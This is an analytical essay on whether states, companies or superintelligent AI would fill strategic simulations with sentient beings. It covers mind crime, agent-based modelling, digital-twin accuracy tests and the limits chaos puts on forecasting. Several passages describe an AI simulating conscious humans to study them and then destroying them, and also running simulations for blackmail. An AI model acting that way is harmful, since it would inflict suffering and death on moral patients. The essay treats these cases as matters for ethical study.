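# Why powerful actors would or would not put sentient beings in their strategic simulations

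## What strategic simulation is and when it could contain sentient beings

A strategic simulation is a computer model of rivals, populations or whole civilizations that an actor runs to choose its own actions better. Governments already have crude ones. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) describes a Central Intelligence Agency tool, developed over two years, that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The tool supplements an older method, in which teams of analysts use spies' reports and public material to write profiles meant to predict how a leader will behave.

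Suppose the agency's successors have far more computing power, and want to know in a crisis whether a rival cabinet will back down if they move a fleet. They could represent the cabinet as a few equations, as a set of chatbots, or as twenty people simulated in such detail that each weighs the options, argues with the others and worries about a daughter in the capital. If that much detail is enough for experience, the last model contains frightened people, and rerunning the crisis ten thousand times with small variations would frighten them each time. Would a powerful actor want that model when others that need less computing power are available?

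"Simulator" here means the actor who runs the simulation, such as a state, a company, an artificial superintelligence or a future civilization, and never the machine or the program. Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces the parts and processes of what it models. A simulation can have high fidelity in some respects and low fidelity in others. For example, it may track a country's grain supply to the tonne but represent all its citizens with a single demand curve. The people modelled are often making plans about the simulator too, so two terms from game theory are also useful. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. A mixed strategy is a plan to choose between acts at random, with fixed odds for each.

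A strategic simulation can have serious consequences even if it contains no sentient beings. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, describes a future in which a regional power concludes from its wargames and economic models that it is losing its advantage and that its neighbours will attack within the decade. It strikes first, other countries join in, and the war goes nuclear. This could happen whether or not the figures in the wargames felt anything. Saad accordingly defines simulations by their function, as systems that someone designs and creates to model other processes, and treats whether they contain conscious minds as a separate question.

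### What sentience would require

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters morally for its own sake. Most people would count a dog as one, but not a thermostat. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* holds that machine minds with conscious experiences, desires, and the ability to reason and decide for themselves could have moral status. The sentience threshold is the level or kind of fidelity, if there is one, at which a simulated person becomes sentient. Nobody knows where it lies, and the transition may be gradual.

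A software simulation could contain sentient beings only if what philosophers call substrate independence is true, meaning that experience depends on which computation takes place and not on the material that carries it out. The right program on silicon would then feel what a brain feels. If the assumption is false, a perfect software model of a terrified minister would predict his every word without feeling any terror, and the moral problem would not arise. *The Interests of Digital Minds* acknowledges that there are no clear, universally agreed criteria for when a system has experiences, and that some people doubt any machine could ever be conscious. A simulator could avoid relying on the assumption by using living bodies, but Godfrey-Smith (2023) assumes that any biologically based set-up would be expensive, and that simulating large numbers of people requires a "pure" simulation in which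 they are just software. The moral problem therefore depends on substrate independence in the largest simulations, where it would be worst. Even if substrate independence is true, it remains an open question which computations are sufficient for experience.

Saad defines a large-scale social simulation as one that models at least tens of thousands of interacting minds, with some cognitive processing in each. Unless a catastrophe or strict regulation halts technical progress, he thinks it more than 90% likely that thousands of these will run within a century for research, entertainment or economic purposes. Rudimentary ones are already feasible, for instance by scaling up strategy games. He gives only about a 60% chance that versions with conscious minds will become feasible in that time. If they do, he sees about a 25% chance that nobody will run them on a large scale. The last two estimates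 together imply roughly a 45% chance of large numbers of simulations with conscious inhabitants. All these figures are one philosopher's guesses, and they cover simulations for every purpose, not just strategy. Saad also expects most large social simulations to have no conscious inhabitants, even if some do.

If conscious simulations are feasible, he guesses there is about a 40% chance that people will run them on a large scale without realizing they are conscious, and about a 60% chance that people will do so intentionally. Both could happen. The first guess is more troubling than the headline figure, because people who don't know their simulations are conscious would see no moral reason to hold back.

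### From a marketing tool to "mind crime"

Novelists explored this problem well before philosophers named it. In Daniel F. Galouye's *Simulacron-3* (1964), a scientist develops a virtual city for market research, to reduce firms' need for opinion polls. The city's inhabitants are conscious and have almost no idea that they are models. The hero, who works on the project, comes to suspect that his own world is also a simulation. Frederik Pohl had written a similar satire of market research in 1955, in which the town is a mechanical scale model and only its inhabitants' minds are in a computer. Galouye adds a motive without malice, since the marketers want good polling data and the conscious people are a by-product of getting it.

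The fullest statement of the problem in fiction is the "Simming Problem" in Iain M. Banks's *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), one of his novels about the Culture, an interstellar society run largely by superintelligent machines called Minds. Banks asks of simulations, "How true to life was it morally justified to be?" He traces simulation from the first animals able to think "if I do this, she does that" through village elders, war games and early computer programs. In his telling, by the time a species reaches the stars, it simulates the results of every large decision before making it. At first the obstacles are practical (too little computing power or disagreement over the initial conditions), and the moral problem arises later, when the models become good.

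According to Banks, most prediction problems, even hard ones, can be solved without simulating individual people. His civilizations breed many rival modelling programs and have them compete to find the one that predicts a group most reliably with the least computation. The right equations are often enough, whether the group is a small ruling clique or an entire civilization. For some questions, though, a useful answer requires modelling the individuals, each with a distinct personality. Banks asks how such models could react so convincingly without also hoping and suffering, but he doesn't argue that they couldn't. If a program can predict how a frightened man will act without itself feeling fear, then fewer of these questions, perhaps none, would require simulating sentient beings.

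But if we grant Banks this step, the copies have the same rights as the originals, starting with the right to life, so switching off the simulation at the end of a run amounts to genocide. A few of his civilizations create and discard living worlds without moral concern, sometimes for fun. Others hold that ending a simulation instantly and without warning causes no suffering and is therefore not wrong. Most are uneasy with both attitudes, and either avoid creating living populations or create them only on the understanding that the simulation will run indefinitely. Banks's characters leave to philosophers the disputed question of whether one must eventually tell the inhabitants what they are.

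Whether painless deletion is wrong depends on what a moral patient can lose. If only felt suffering counts, instantly switching off a simulation is harmless, but if the beings in it also have a claim to go on living, switching it off is still killing on an enormous scale.

Banks also describes a social sanction: civilizations that openly engage in the practice are not entirely welcome in the highest circles of galactic society, which ambitious civilizations most want to join. The small minority he describes includes only those who admit to the practice, leaving open the possibility that others do it secretly. Such a sanction works only against what others can discover. *Dan Nexon on The Hydrogen Sonata* (Nexon, 2012) highlights a more hopeful idea from the same novel, the "Argument of Increasing Decency", according to which cruelty goes with stupidity, so anyone clever enough to build a world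 that could fool a Mind would almost have to be kind. Banks undercuts this idea by suggesting that the apparent link between intelligence and decency might itself be part of the simulators' trick. The novel is not evidence of how real civilizations would behave, but it is useful because it brings together nearly all the relevant factors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), warned in *Nonperson Predicates* that an AI instructed to model the world might form models of people that are themselves people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this problem mind crime in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), meaning wrongs done to morally significant beings inside a computation. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe his main example, in which an AI simulates humans in enough detail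 for them to be conscious, puts them in various situations to learn about psychology and society, and then destroys them. They add that an AI might rerun the evolution of life on Earth to estimate whether it should expect to meet other civilizations, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of Bostrom's chapter, lists two motives of another kind, blackmail and making creatures outside the simulation unsure whether they are in it.

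Yudkowsky later divided the problem according to what the AI is modelling. An AI may model humans because it needs to predict what people will do. He thinks this need could arise even in mundane tasks, since following the directions on a toaster oven means working out what their writer intended. An AI may model civilizations when it considers in detail how intelligent life might develop elsewhere. It might do this because it suspects that aliens are nearby, because it takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, or because its way of making decisions gives weight to copies of it that aliens might be running. A state in a border dispute has reason to model humans, but modelling alien civilizations is for actors with much longer time horizons.

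He argues that the moral question is whether a model is a person, and that it can be one without being a faithful copy of its subject. There could also be more models than people in the world, because a predictor may consider many possible versions of each individual. He grants that an AI advanced enough to understand human minds would usually be too efficient to simulate them by brute force, and would instead work with probabilities spread over many possible humans at once. But he thinks this more efficient method might still contain enough person-like computation to be conscious.

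Yudkowsky says mind crime of this kind could exceed all human tragedy to date by orders of magnitude, but would not be an "astronomical disaster" because humanity's future would survive it. A catastrophe of that size could well count as a suffering risk, or s-risk, which is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Sotala and Gloor take "astronomical" to mean vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far, while Yudkowsky is comparing the harm with the loss of the whole future.

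### A rule for the simulator's books

Put the pressures together and they suggest a rough piece of bookkeeping. A simulator gains from crossing the sentience threshold only if

*A* > *C* + *S* + *W* + *R*

*A* is the value of the added accuracy over the best method that involves no sentient beings. *C* is the cost of the added computation. *S* is the sanctions the simulator can expect from law, allies or public opinion, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. *W* is the weight the simulator gives to the beings' welfare. *R* is the expected loss, if any, from how the simulator's own simulators would treat it, since it may be living in a simulation too.

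*A* compares a sentient model with the best non-sentient one, and this comparison is easy to get wrong. Suppose a ministry faces a decision in which choosing correctly is worth 1,000 units more than choosing wrongly. Its best non-sentient model would lead it to the correct choice 80% of the time, and a model with sentient people in it would do so 83% of the time. The sentient model is then worth only 30 units to the ministry, because the non-sentient model would already provide the other 800. If the extra computation uses up 10 of those 30 units, the sentient model is not worth using once the remaining three entries add up to more than 20. If the stakes were a thousand times higher, the sentient model would be worth 30,000 units, and the same entries would be tiny by comparison.

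This is an aid to thought. Nobody has measured any of the entries, and real governments do not decide this way. *W* is smaller the more the simulator doubts that the simulation contains sentient beings. It is zero if the simulator is sure that there are none, which is how Saad's unwitting cases would come about. *W* can also be negative, and so count in favour of including sentient beings, if the simulator expects their lives to go well and cares that they do. Someone who regards deleting a mind as murder will not weigh *W* against the benefits at all.

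The rule concerns only whether to simulate in sentient detail. People often confuse that decision with two others, whether to simulate at all and how to treat any beings that result, but the reasons for one decision don't necessarily apply to the others. Declining to simulate can harm people, because governments that never test a policy in a model test it on their citizens. Saad notes that simulated tests could lower the risks to both the outside world and the participants, and might even allow the participants to consent. An actor that does simulate can stay below the threshold for sentience, as some of Banks's civilizations do, and still get most of its answers.

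How a simulator treats the people it creates is a separate question. If a ministry simulates a siege, the need for accuracy may explain why it includes thinking people and lets them go hungry, since a siege without hunger would give the wrong answer. Accuracy cannot explain why the ministry deletes them the next morning, because it already has its forecast by then. The remaining reason to delete them is that keeping them takes resources. Yudkowsky mentions, as one avenue for research, an AI that would store the people it computes instead of discarding them, and would keep the ones it models happy or at least free from suffering. Storing people presumably takes far fewer resources than running them indefinitely, which is what the more scrupulous of Banks's civilizations do, so even a simulator with a small *W* might store them.

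## What a simulator gains by modelling individuals

In the rule above, *A*, the value of the added accuracy, is the main reason a simulator would cross the sentience threshold. It depends on how inaccurate simpler models are. The usual simpler model is a handful of equations that relate totals, such as output, prices or the number of people on the streets, which an analyst fits to past data. These equations work well when many people decide more or less independently, their differences average out, and the future resembles the past. Powerful actors often care most about situations where at least one of these conditions doesn't hold.

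### Where equations for a whole population break down

Modelling individuals helps a simulator most when only a few people decide the outcome. If each of a million depositors has an independent 40% chance of withdrawing their savings in a crisis, the share who withdraw will almost certainly fall within a fifth of a percentage point of 40%, and the bank can forecast it without knowing anything about any one of them. If five members of a war council each have an independent 40% chance of voting to attack, the chance of a majority for war is about 32%, and averages can't improve that forecast. But an analyst who learned that three of the five had already decided to attack would raise the figure to nearly 100%. That is why intelligence agencies wrote profiles of foreign leaders long before the CIA built chatbots of them.

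Differences between people can matter in a crowd too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic example in 1978. A hundred people stand in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will riot if one other person does, one if two others do, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all hundred are rioting. But if someone who needs to see two rioters replaces the person who needed one, the first person breaks a window and nobody joins in. The average number of rioters a person needs to see has barely changed (from 49.5 to 49.51), so an equation based on the average would give the same forecast for both crowds. *SocialSim*, a page from the Pentagon research agency DARPA on a programme to simulate online behaviour, also says that models that assume mostly uniform behaviour scale easily to huge populations but can be inaccurate when the population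 contains distinct kinds of people.

Unprecedented situations are also a problem for equations fitted to past data. Nobody has data on how a modern country behaves in the month after a nuclear strike on its capital, and equations fitted to floods and general strikes can only extend the patterns of those events. A model made of people would still have some familiar parts, because parents will look for their children and drivers will run out of fuel. The modeller hopes that these familiar reactions will combine into a realistic forecast of an unfamiliar event. But people might also react in new ways, in which case the simulated people would be wrong too.

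The fourth failure is the least obvious, because the equations fit well until someone acts on them. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), described it in the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies, and economists now call his argument the Lucas critique. These models have the general form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ)

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* covers outside influences, including whatever the government controls, *ε* is random shocks, and *θ* is a set of fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, an economist changes *x* and leaves *θ* alone. But *θ* summarizes how people made their decisions, and they made them partly in light of the policies they expected. If the policy changes, *θ* can change too.

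Lucas works through the case of household spending. Suppose people spend a fraction *k* of their permanent income, meaning the income they expect to last, and largely ignore temporary windfalls. An economist who sees only total income will estimate that each extra dollar raises spending by

*k* × Var(permanent) / [Var(permanent) + Var(temporary)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much each kind of income fluctuates. To put invented numbers on it, let *k* be 0.9 and the variances 4 and 1. The estimate is then 0.72, and the government concludes that households will spend 72 cents of each extra dollar. It starts sending out one-off payments at irregular intervals to stimulate the economy. Temporary income now fluctuates much more, and if its variance rises to 4, the true figure drops to 0.45. Households want exactly what they wanted before, and the old estimate was a good one until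 the government used it.

His main target was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Some economists had inferred from it that permanent inflation would permanently lower unemployment. He accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but held that their simulations of alternative policies "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the policies' actual consequences. He also pointed out that forecasters themselves did not treat *θ* as fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, kept re-estimating their equations, and adjusted their forecasts for recent errors.

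Anyone who uses a strategic simulation to choose between acts faces the problem Lucas described, since each option is a change of policy (and a rival may be studying the simulator's policy in return). The remedy is to model what people want and how they form expectations, and to derive their behaviour from that. This is a strong argument for modelling decisions but a much weaker one for modelling minds, because Lucas's own forward-looking consumer, who has a goal and predicts future income from a weighted average of past income, can be written in one line of algebra.

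### How an agent-based model works

The standard way to build a population out of individuals is an agent-based model. To model how people respond to a rumour that a bank is about to fail, a modeller might create 100,000 agents, each a short record in a computer's memory listing its savings, acquaintances and level of nervousness. A rule determines how an agent acts on what it can observe, for example "withdraw everything if more than a fifth of your acquaintances have done so". The agents share an environment, in this case a bank with limited cash.

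The program then advances in small time steps. In each step it applies the rule to each agent in turn and subtracts any withdrawals from the bank's cash, and in the next step the agents respond to the changed situation. After thirty steps the modeller checks whether the bank has survived. Any bank run results from the agents' interactions, since the program contains no equation for one. Because chance plays a part, the modeller repeats the simulation with varied starting points (an ensemble) and counts how often the bank fails. *From Individual to Society* (2024), a survey of simulations built on language models, distinguishes testing whether single agents behave like people from testing whether the totals match real totals, and a model can pass one test and fail the other.

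The agents in this example are very simple, but modellers can gradually enrich them. An agent with a memory can run earlier in this panic if it lost its savings in the last one. Modellers can also add an emotion, often as a number that rises when others panic and fades with time, so that the agent can act differently on a calm day and a frightening one. *Deep Agent* (2020), from a team in the SocialSim programme, argues that a psychologically plausible agent needs emotions, social ties and bounded rationality, meaning that it decides with limited information and limited thought. The paper criticises "shallow" models for fitting equations to a single phenomenon and becoming brittle.

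Simulating agents that plan requires more components. *POSIM* (2026), which simulates the spread of public opinion on social media, gives agents separate steps for updating their beliefs and working out what they want before they act. The agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The experiment compares them with rule-based agents that draw their actions from past frequencies, and with language-model agents that skip the separate steps. Because the rest of the simulated world stays the same, this is a good test of what the extra components contribute.

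Language models make agents easy to build, since an agent can be little more than a written description of a character, a file of memories and a request for the character's next action. Saad mentions a 2023 experiment that placed 25 such agents in a virtual social setting. Keeping such agents in character is hard. *PsyMemBehav* (2026), which tries to improve simulated social-media users with memory and psychological reasoning, lists unstable identities, unrealistic access to information and behaviour with little basis in what people do among the known problems.

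### White's argument from survival

The philosopher Jeffrey White makes the most ambitious claim for psychological detail. *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization* (White 2015) treats threats that could end civilization, such as nuclear war, as problems of coordination among billions of people, where a fix in one area tends to cause trouble in another. Since nobody can safely experiment with a real nuclear war, White proposes simulating possible futures so that people can see how each would turn out and agree on one. These simulations need realistic psychology because political behaviour depends on motives that simpler models leave out, such as the principles people die and kill for.

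White starts with CLARION, a model of the mind by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun. It has a lower level of implicit habits and an upper level of explicit concepts, and its agents have eleven distinctly social drives. Sun used it to examine Adam Smith's "invisible hand" by simulating how apparently selfish habits could produce benefits for everyone. White proposes combining such models with neuroscience, robotics and social science until they cover whole societies. He concludes that a civilization like ours probably needs such simulations to get past the threat of self-extinction and stay past it.

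If he is right, *A* includes the survival of the civilization and could outweigh every other entry in the rule. White also expects that consciousness can be modelled. Drawing on the roboticist Jun Tani, he describes consciousness as what it feels like for a system to find itself in error and have to correct its plans. On this view, a society-sized simulation whose agents keep discovering their mistakes would plausibly contain many conscious beings.

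But White shows at most that good simulations would help. He doesn't compare psychologically realistic simulations with simpler models, treaties, hotlines or other alternatives, so he hasn't shown that survival depends on them. Humanity has survived seventy years of nuclear standoff without them, though luck may have played a large part. White's own principle of efficiency also counts against him. He holds that a simulation should contain only as much complexity as its purpose requires, and he reasons that if we are simulated, "the lives and sufferings of a great many geniuses" must be essential to the purpose. But someone applying that principle when designing a simulation would look for the simplest model that served the purpose, and might find one that contains no one who suffers.

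### What governments and companies have built

Powerful actors have wanted population-sized simulations for at least two decades. In 2004, Purdue University described an exercise in which about 40 players from the US military's Joint Forces Command, the university and Fortune 500 companies took on roles and interacted with artificial agents designed to mimic the ethnic, gender and behavioural variety of real people. The software, called SEAS, began in military war-gaming and was by then also used in business and politics.

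Two years later, the same partners proposed a much larger simulation in a concept paper, *Sentient World Simulation (SWS)* (2006). It would be a "synthetic mirror of the real world" that ran continuously and updated itself from news, opinion polls and economic reports. The paper stresses the model's ability to sense real events and adapt to them. Despite its title, it does not claim that the simulated people would feel anything. Its agents do have memories, and some of its models cover rioting and rising "emotional arousal" over a period of hours. One planned use was to test psychological operations on simulated populations before trying them on real ones.

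Joint Forces Command used a prototype in Urban Resolve 2015, an exercise set in a simulated city. Eight copies of the SEAS environment ran at once so planners could compare courses of action. In one part of the exercise, the public's opinion of the player's side determined how willing a district's residents were to pass on intelligence. The concept paper describes how these parts fit together but reports no test of whether the model predicted any real event. A 2007 article from The Register, excerpted in LittleSis' *Influenced by Synthetic Environment for Analysis and Simulation (SEAS)*, reports that SEAS then covered 62 nations with one agent for every 100 people. Alok Chaturvedi, who led the technical work at Purdue, wanted one agent for every person on the planet, and said the US Army had already reached that ratio in a version it used to look for potential recruits.

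SocialSim is more informative because it tested its models against what real people did next. According to DARPA, the government relied on small teams of experts to guess how information would spread online, and nobody knew how accurate those guesses were. The programme, now finished, paid research teams to make better predictions with simulations. One award, for the Deep Agent project, was $6.2 million between October 2017 and December 2021, according to UCF's *DARPA SocialSim*.

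*Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (Blythe, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the winning entries in a challenge to predict a month of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. The entry simulated about 3 million users, who took 30 million actions on 6 million projects. Modelling the whole population mattered, because samples of even hundreds of thousands of users gave inconsistent and often misleading results. None of the six kinds of agent the team tried was best on every measure, but the most successful overall was very simple. It counted how often each user had taken each kind of action on each project, then drew that user's future actions at random in the same proportions. The simulation ran on a single computer in about 20 minutes.

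The researchers say the method succeeded because it kept separate information on every user and because GitHub users change their habits slowly. So modelling individuals helped, as the accuracy case predicts, even though each "individual" was a table of frequencies with no beliefs or feelings. One obvious weakness is that the method can only predict that people will return to projects they have already worked on, so the team had to add other rules for anything new. One ordinary month on GitHub is also an easy test for a model of habits. A coup or a bank panic would be much harder, and the result doesn't show whether more mind-like agents would do better there.

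A later paper from the programme, *Large-scale agent-based simulations of online social networks*, covers hundreds of thousands of users across Twitter, Reddit and GitHub. It also uses statistical learning from past behaviour, here to predict when each agent will act.

Since then interest has shifted to language models. The CIA's virtual leaders are one example, and companies now sell simulated customers and voters. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the start-up Simile raised $100 million and that its competitor Aaru reached a headline valuation of $1 billion. These sums show demand, but they are weak evidence of accuracy. *PolicySimEval* (Kang, 2025), a benchmark of 20 full policy scenarios, 65 narrower tasks and 200 automatically generated ones, found a gap between what current agent-based simulations can do and what real policy evaluation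 needs.

### What personal detail has bought in tests

Simile grew out of a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. These agents did better than agents built from demographic facts alone. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, they scored 85% in relative accuracy, which is an agent's accuracy divided by the rate at which the person repeats their own answers when asked again. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, an agent that matches 68% of their answers scores 85%.

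Peng and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this high score. The data are not public, it is unclear how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions, and the language model may have seen results from well-known surveys in training. A second study, Twin-2K-500, built "digital twins" of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins reached 88% relative accuracy but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in humans. The study did not compare them with twins built from demographics alone.

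Peng and colleagues therefore asked the Twin-2K-500 participants new questions. They ran 19 pre-registered studies, fixing the outcomes and basic tests in advance. The studies involved 1,784 people and covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin was a language model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, whose instructions included about 128,000 characters of one person's earlier answers. The researchers compared the twins with versions given only 14 demographic facts, versions given no personal information, and random guesses. Accuracy is one minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Correlation measures how well the twins predict which people score higher than others.

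| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model, no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model, 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Language model, answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of extra answers per person barely improved accuracy, and the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The full twins beat random guessing by 0.119, but the language model beat it by 0.105 with no information about the person.

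Correlation did improve, although 0.197 is still low. Twins can rank people correctly and still miss their actual answers, so correlation can rise without the average error falling. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Their demographic twins' ratings might be 3 and 3, and their full twins' ratings 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point on average, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control. A ruler who wants to know which of forty generals is most likely to join a coup needs this kind of ranking, so the extra detail could help him, although with a correlation of about 0.2 he would still be wrong about many of them.

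The errors also followed patterns that matter for strategy. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The correlation between twins' and humans' answers was lower on political questions. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with moderate views, more education and higher incomes, which suggests that twins would simulate a radical faction less accurately. Twins also tended to know facts that their humans did not, and to reason better. They estimated a population's average answer about as well as a sample of ten real people would.

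The researchers also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the participants' data, but the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. Summaries a tenth as long as the full record of each person did about as well. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In its tests, models filled in personality questionnaires as particular people, using either text those people had written or their true personality scores. In many set-ups the answers stayed close to those expected of people in general, so a low average error did not show that the model had captured a particular person. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. Better models may improve on these results, and a questionnaire is a poor stand-in for a cabinet in a crisis.

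None of these studies measures what a more mind-like model would add, because giving a model more data about a person does not necessarily make it more mind-like. The full twins and the demographic twins ran on the same language model and differed only in how much text about the person it received. If that model has no experiences when it receives 14 facts, it is hard to see why a longer file would give it any. The GitHub agents had detailed personal records but no psychology. A simulated villager could have memories, fears and plans without being based on a real person. A state could collect a lifetime of data on every minister in a rival government and use it only to fill in a table of frequencies.

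## Why extra detail yields less and less in chaotic systems

Suppose that, despite these disappointing tests, a simulator builds a model of a rival country that includes every minister's memories and every warehouse's stock of grain. Some of the starting values will still be slightly wrong, because nobody can measure a country exactly. Such errors stay small or fade in a stable system, but in a chaotic one they grow until even a forecast that started out nearly perfect is no better than a guess. If societies are chaotic, the value of the added accuracy, *A*, may level off long before the model is complete.

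### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Call the starting error *δ*, and suppose errors grow at a constant rate *λ*. After a time *t* the error is *δ* exp(*λt*), where exp means the number 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. The forecast is useful until the error reaches *Δ*, the largest error the simulator can tolerate. Setting *δ* exp(*λT*) equal to *Δ* and solving for *T* gives the forecast horizon:

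*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Say *λ* is one per year, so errors grow about 2.7-fold each year, and a ministry can tolerate an error 100 times as large as the one it starts with. Its horizon is ln 100, or 4.6 years. Then it improves its spying so much that the starting error shrinks a thousandfold. This adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 years. To gain another 6.9 years the ministry needs a further thousandfold improvement, which means measuring the country a million times better than it did originally. Money can reduce *δ*, but *λ* is a property of the country.

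The formula is only a rough guide, because *λ* is rarely a single number. In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) point out that the formula strictly holds only while both errors are tiny. Their example is turbulent air, where an ordinary wind contains whirls of every size from a kilometre down to less than a millimetre. By their scaling rules, errors in the smallest whirls grow about 2.7-fold every three thousandths of a second. Measuring those whirls a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by roughly two hundredths of a second. Weather forecasts still work for days because errors in a storm system grow far more slowly than in a tiny whirl.

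### Lorenz's finite horizon

Under the simple formula, the prediction horizon grows slowly but without limit as the simulation becomes more detailed. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some systems do have a limit. He suggested that in certain fluids with motion on many scales, two states that differ by a tiny error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Some physicists call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary sensitivity to starting conditions.

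Extra detail can yield less and less when errors at finer scales grow faster. For example, a model might represent a country at the level of the whole nation, its cities, their neighbourhoods, the households in them, and so on. An error about the cities might take a year to spoil the national forecast, an error about neighbourhoods half a year to spoil the picture of the cities, and an error about households a quarter of a year to spoil the picture of the neighbourhoods, with the time halving at each finer scale.

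A model that is wrong about the cities has a forecast horizon of one year. If it gets the cities right and is wrong only about neighbourhoods, the horizon is a year and a half. Getting the neighbourhoods right too extends it to a year and nine months. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, so even infinite detail gives a horizon of only two years. Ten scales bring the horizon within a day of that limit.

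*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) states that the forecast horizon is finite if the growth rate rises fast enough as the error gets smaller. If errors took a year to grow at every scale, each smaller scale would add a year to the horizon, without limit. In the scaling argument for turbulence in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, each halving of scale multiplies the growth time by about 0.63, so the times add up to about 2.7 times the first.

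The two results differ greatly in practice. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) reports that early attempts to measure error growth in large-scale models of the atmosphere put the doubling time at about five days. If errors grew at that rate at every scale, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or 50 days. Lorenz estimated that the total limit on weather forecasts was slightly over two weeks.

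Lorenz's result is still a hypothesis, since nobody has proved that the full equations of fluid motion have such a limit. It is also unclear whether errors at the smallest scales are what limits real forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) looked at ensemble simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that errors in the large-scale picture may often limit regional forecasts. This weakens Lorenz's explanation, but it doesn't support simulating finer detail, because better coarse measurements would help more.

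It is also unclear how far any of this applies to societies, which have no agreed value of *λ*. Societies do resemble chaotic systems in some ways. A person's mood can change in an hour, a household's plans in a month and a constitution perhaps once in a generation, and occasionally a small event affects a whole society. In Sarajevo in 1914, a driver's wrong turn brought an archduke face to face with his assassin. But societies also absorb small disturbances, as when a minister falls ill and a deputy gives the same speech.

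If societies have a finite prediction horizon, how much a forecast gains from simulating sentient beings depends on the level of detail sentience requires. If sentience requires simulating individual neurons, which change in thousandths of a second, that detail would be among the least useful for a forecast of next year.

### Errors in the model's own equations

So far the model has had the right equations but the wrong starting point. In every model of a society, the equations are also wrong to some degree. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) discusses the effects of this second kind of error, called structural model error.

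A small extension of the horizon formula shows why this matters. Suppose the faulty equations add new error at a steady rate *ε*, on top of the growth of the old error. The horizon becomes

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln[(*Δ* + *ε*/*λ*) / (*δ* + *ε*/*λ*)]

Let *λ* again be one per year, the tolerable error 1, the starting error 0.001, and *ε* 0.001 per year. The horizon is then 6.2 years. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately raises it to 6.9 years. This adds about eight months, whereas the same improvement added 6.9 years when the equations were right. Perfect measurement would extend the horizon by less than another day.

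Frigg and his co-authors make the stronger claim that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model can make its probabilities misleading, as well as its individual forecasts. With perfect equations, a simulator can cope with chaos by using an ensemble of runs to estimate the probability of war instead of relying on a single forecast, but they argue that structural error rules this out. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, likewise argue that ensembles deal with uncertainty about the starting point but not with structural error. To take an extreme case, a model that wrongly assumes generals always obey orders will not produce a coup even in ten thousand runs.

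Critics deny that this is a general threat to forecasting. Meteorologists also use imperfect equations, yet their probabilities are useful. But meteorologists can compare thousands of past forecasts with the weather that followed and correct their models. A government that wants the probability of a nuclear exchange has no such record, so Frigg's warning is more worrying for nuclear forecasts than for weather forecasts.

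Structural error can also be a reason to add detail. A model that represents what households want avoids the mistake Lucas found in the old spending equations. But every added part needs its own equations and starting values, and modelers have to guess any that nobody has measured. Only testing can show whether the added detail removes more error than it introduces.

### Attempts to predict people's lives

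The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a study that had followed thousands of American children, born around 2000 in large cities, through interviews with their parents and teachers, home visits and tests. The organizers gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also released six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. They asked researchers to predict these outcomes for families whose results they had withheld.

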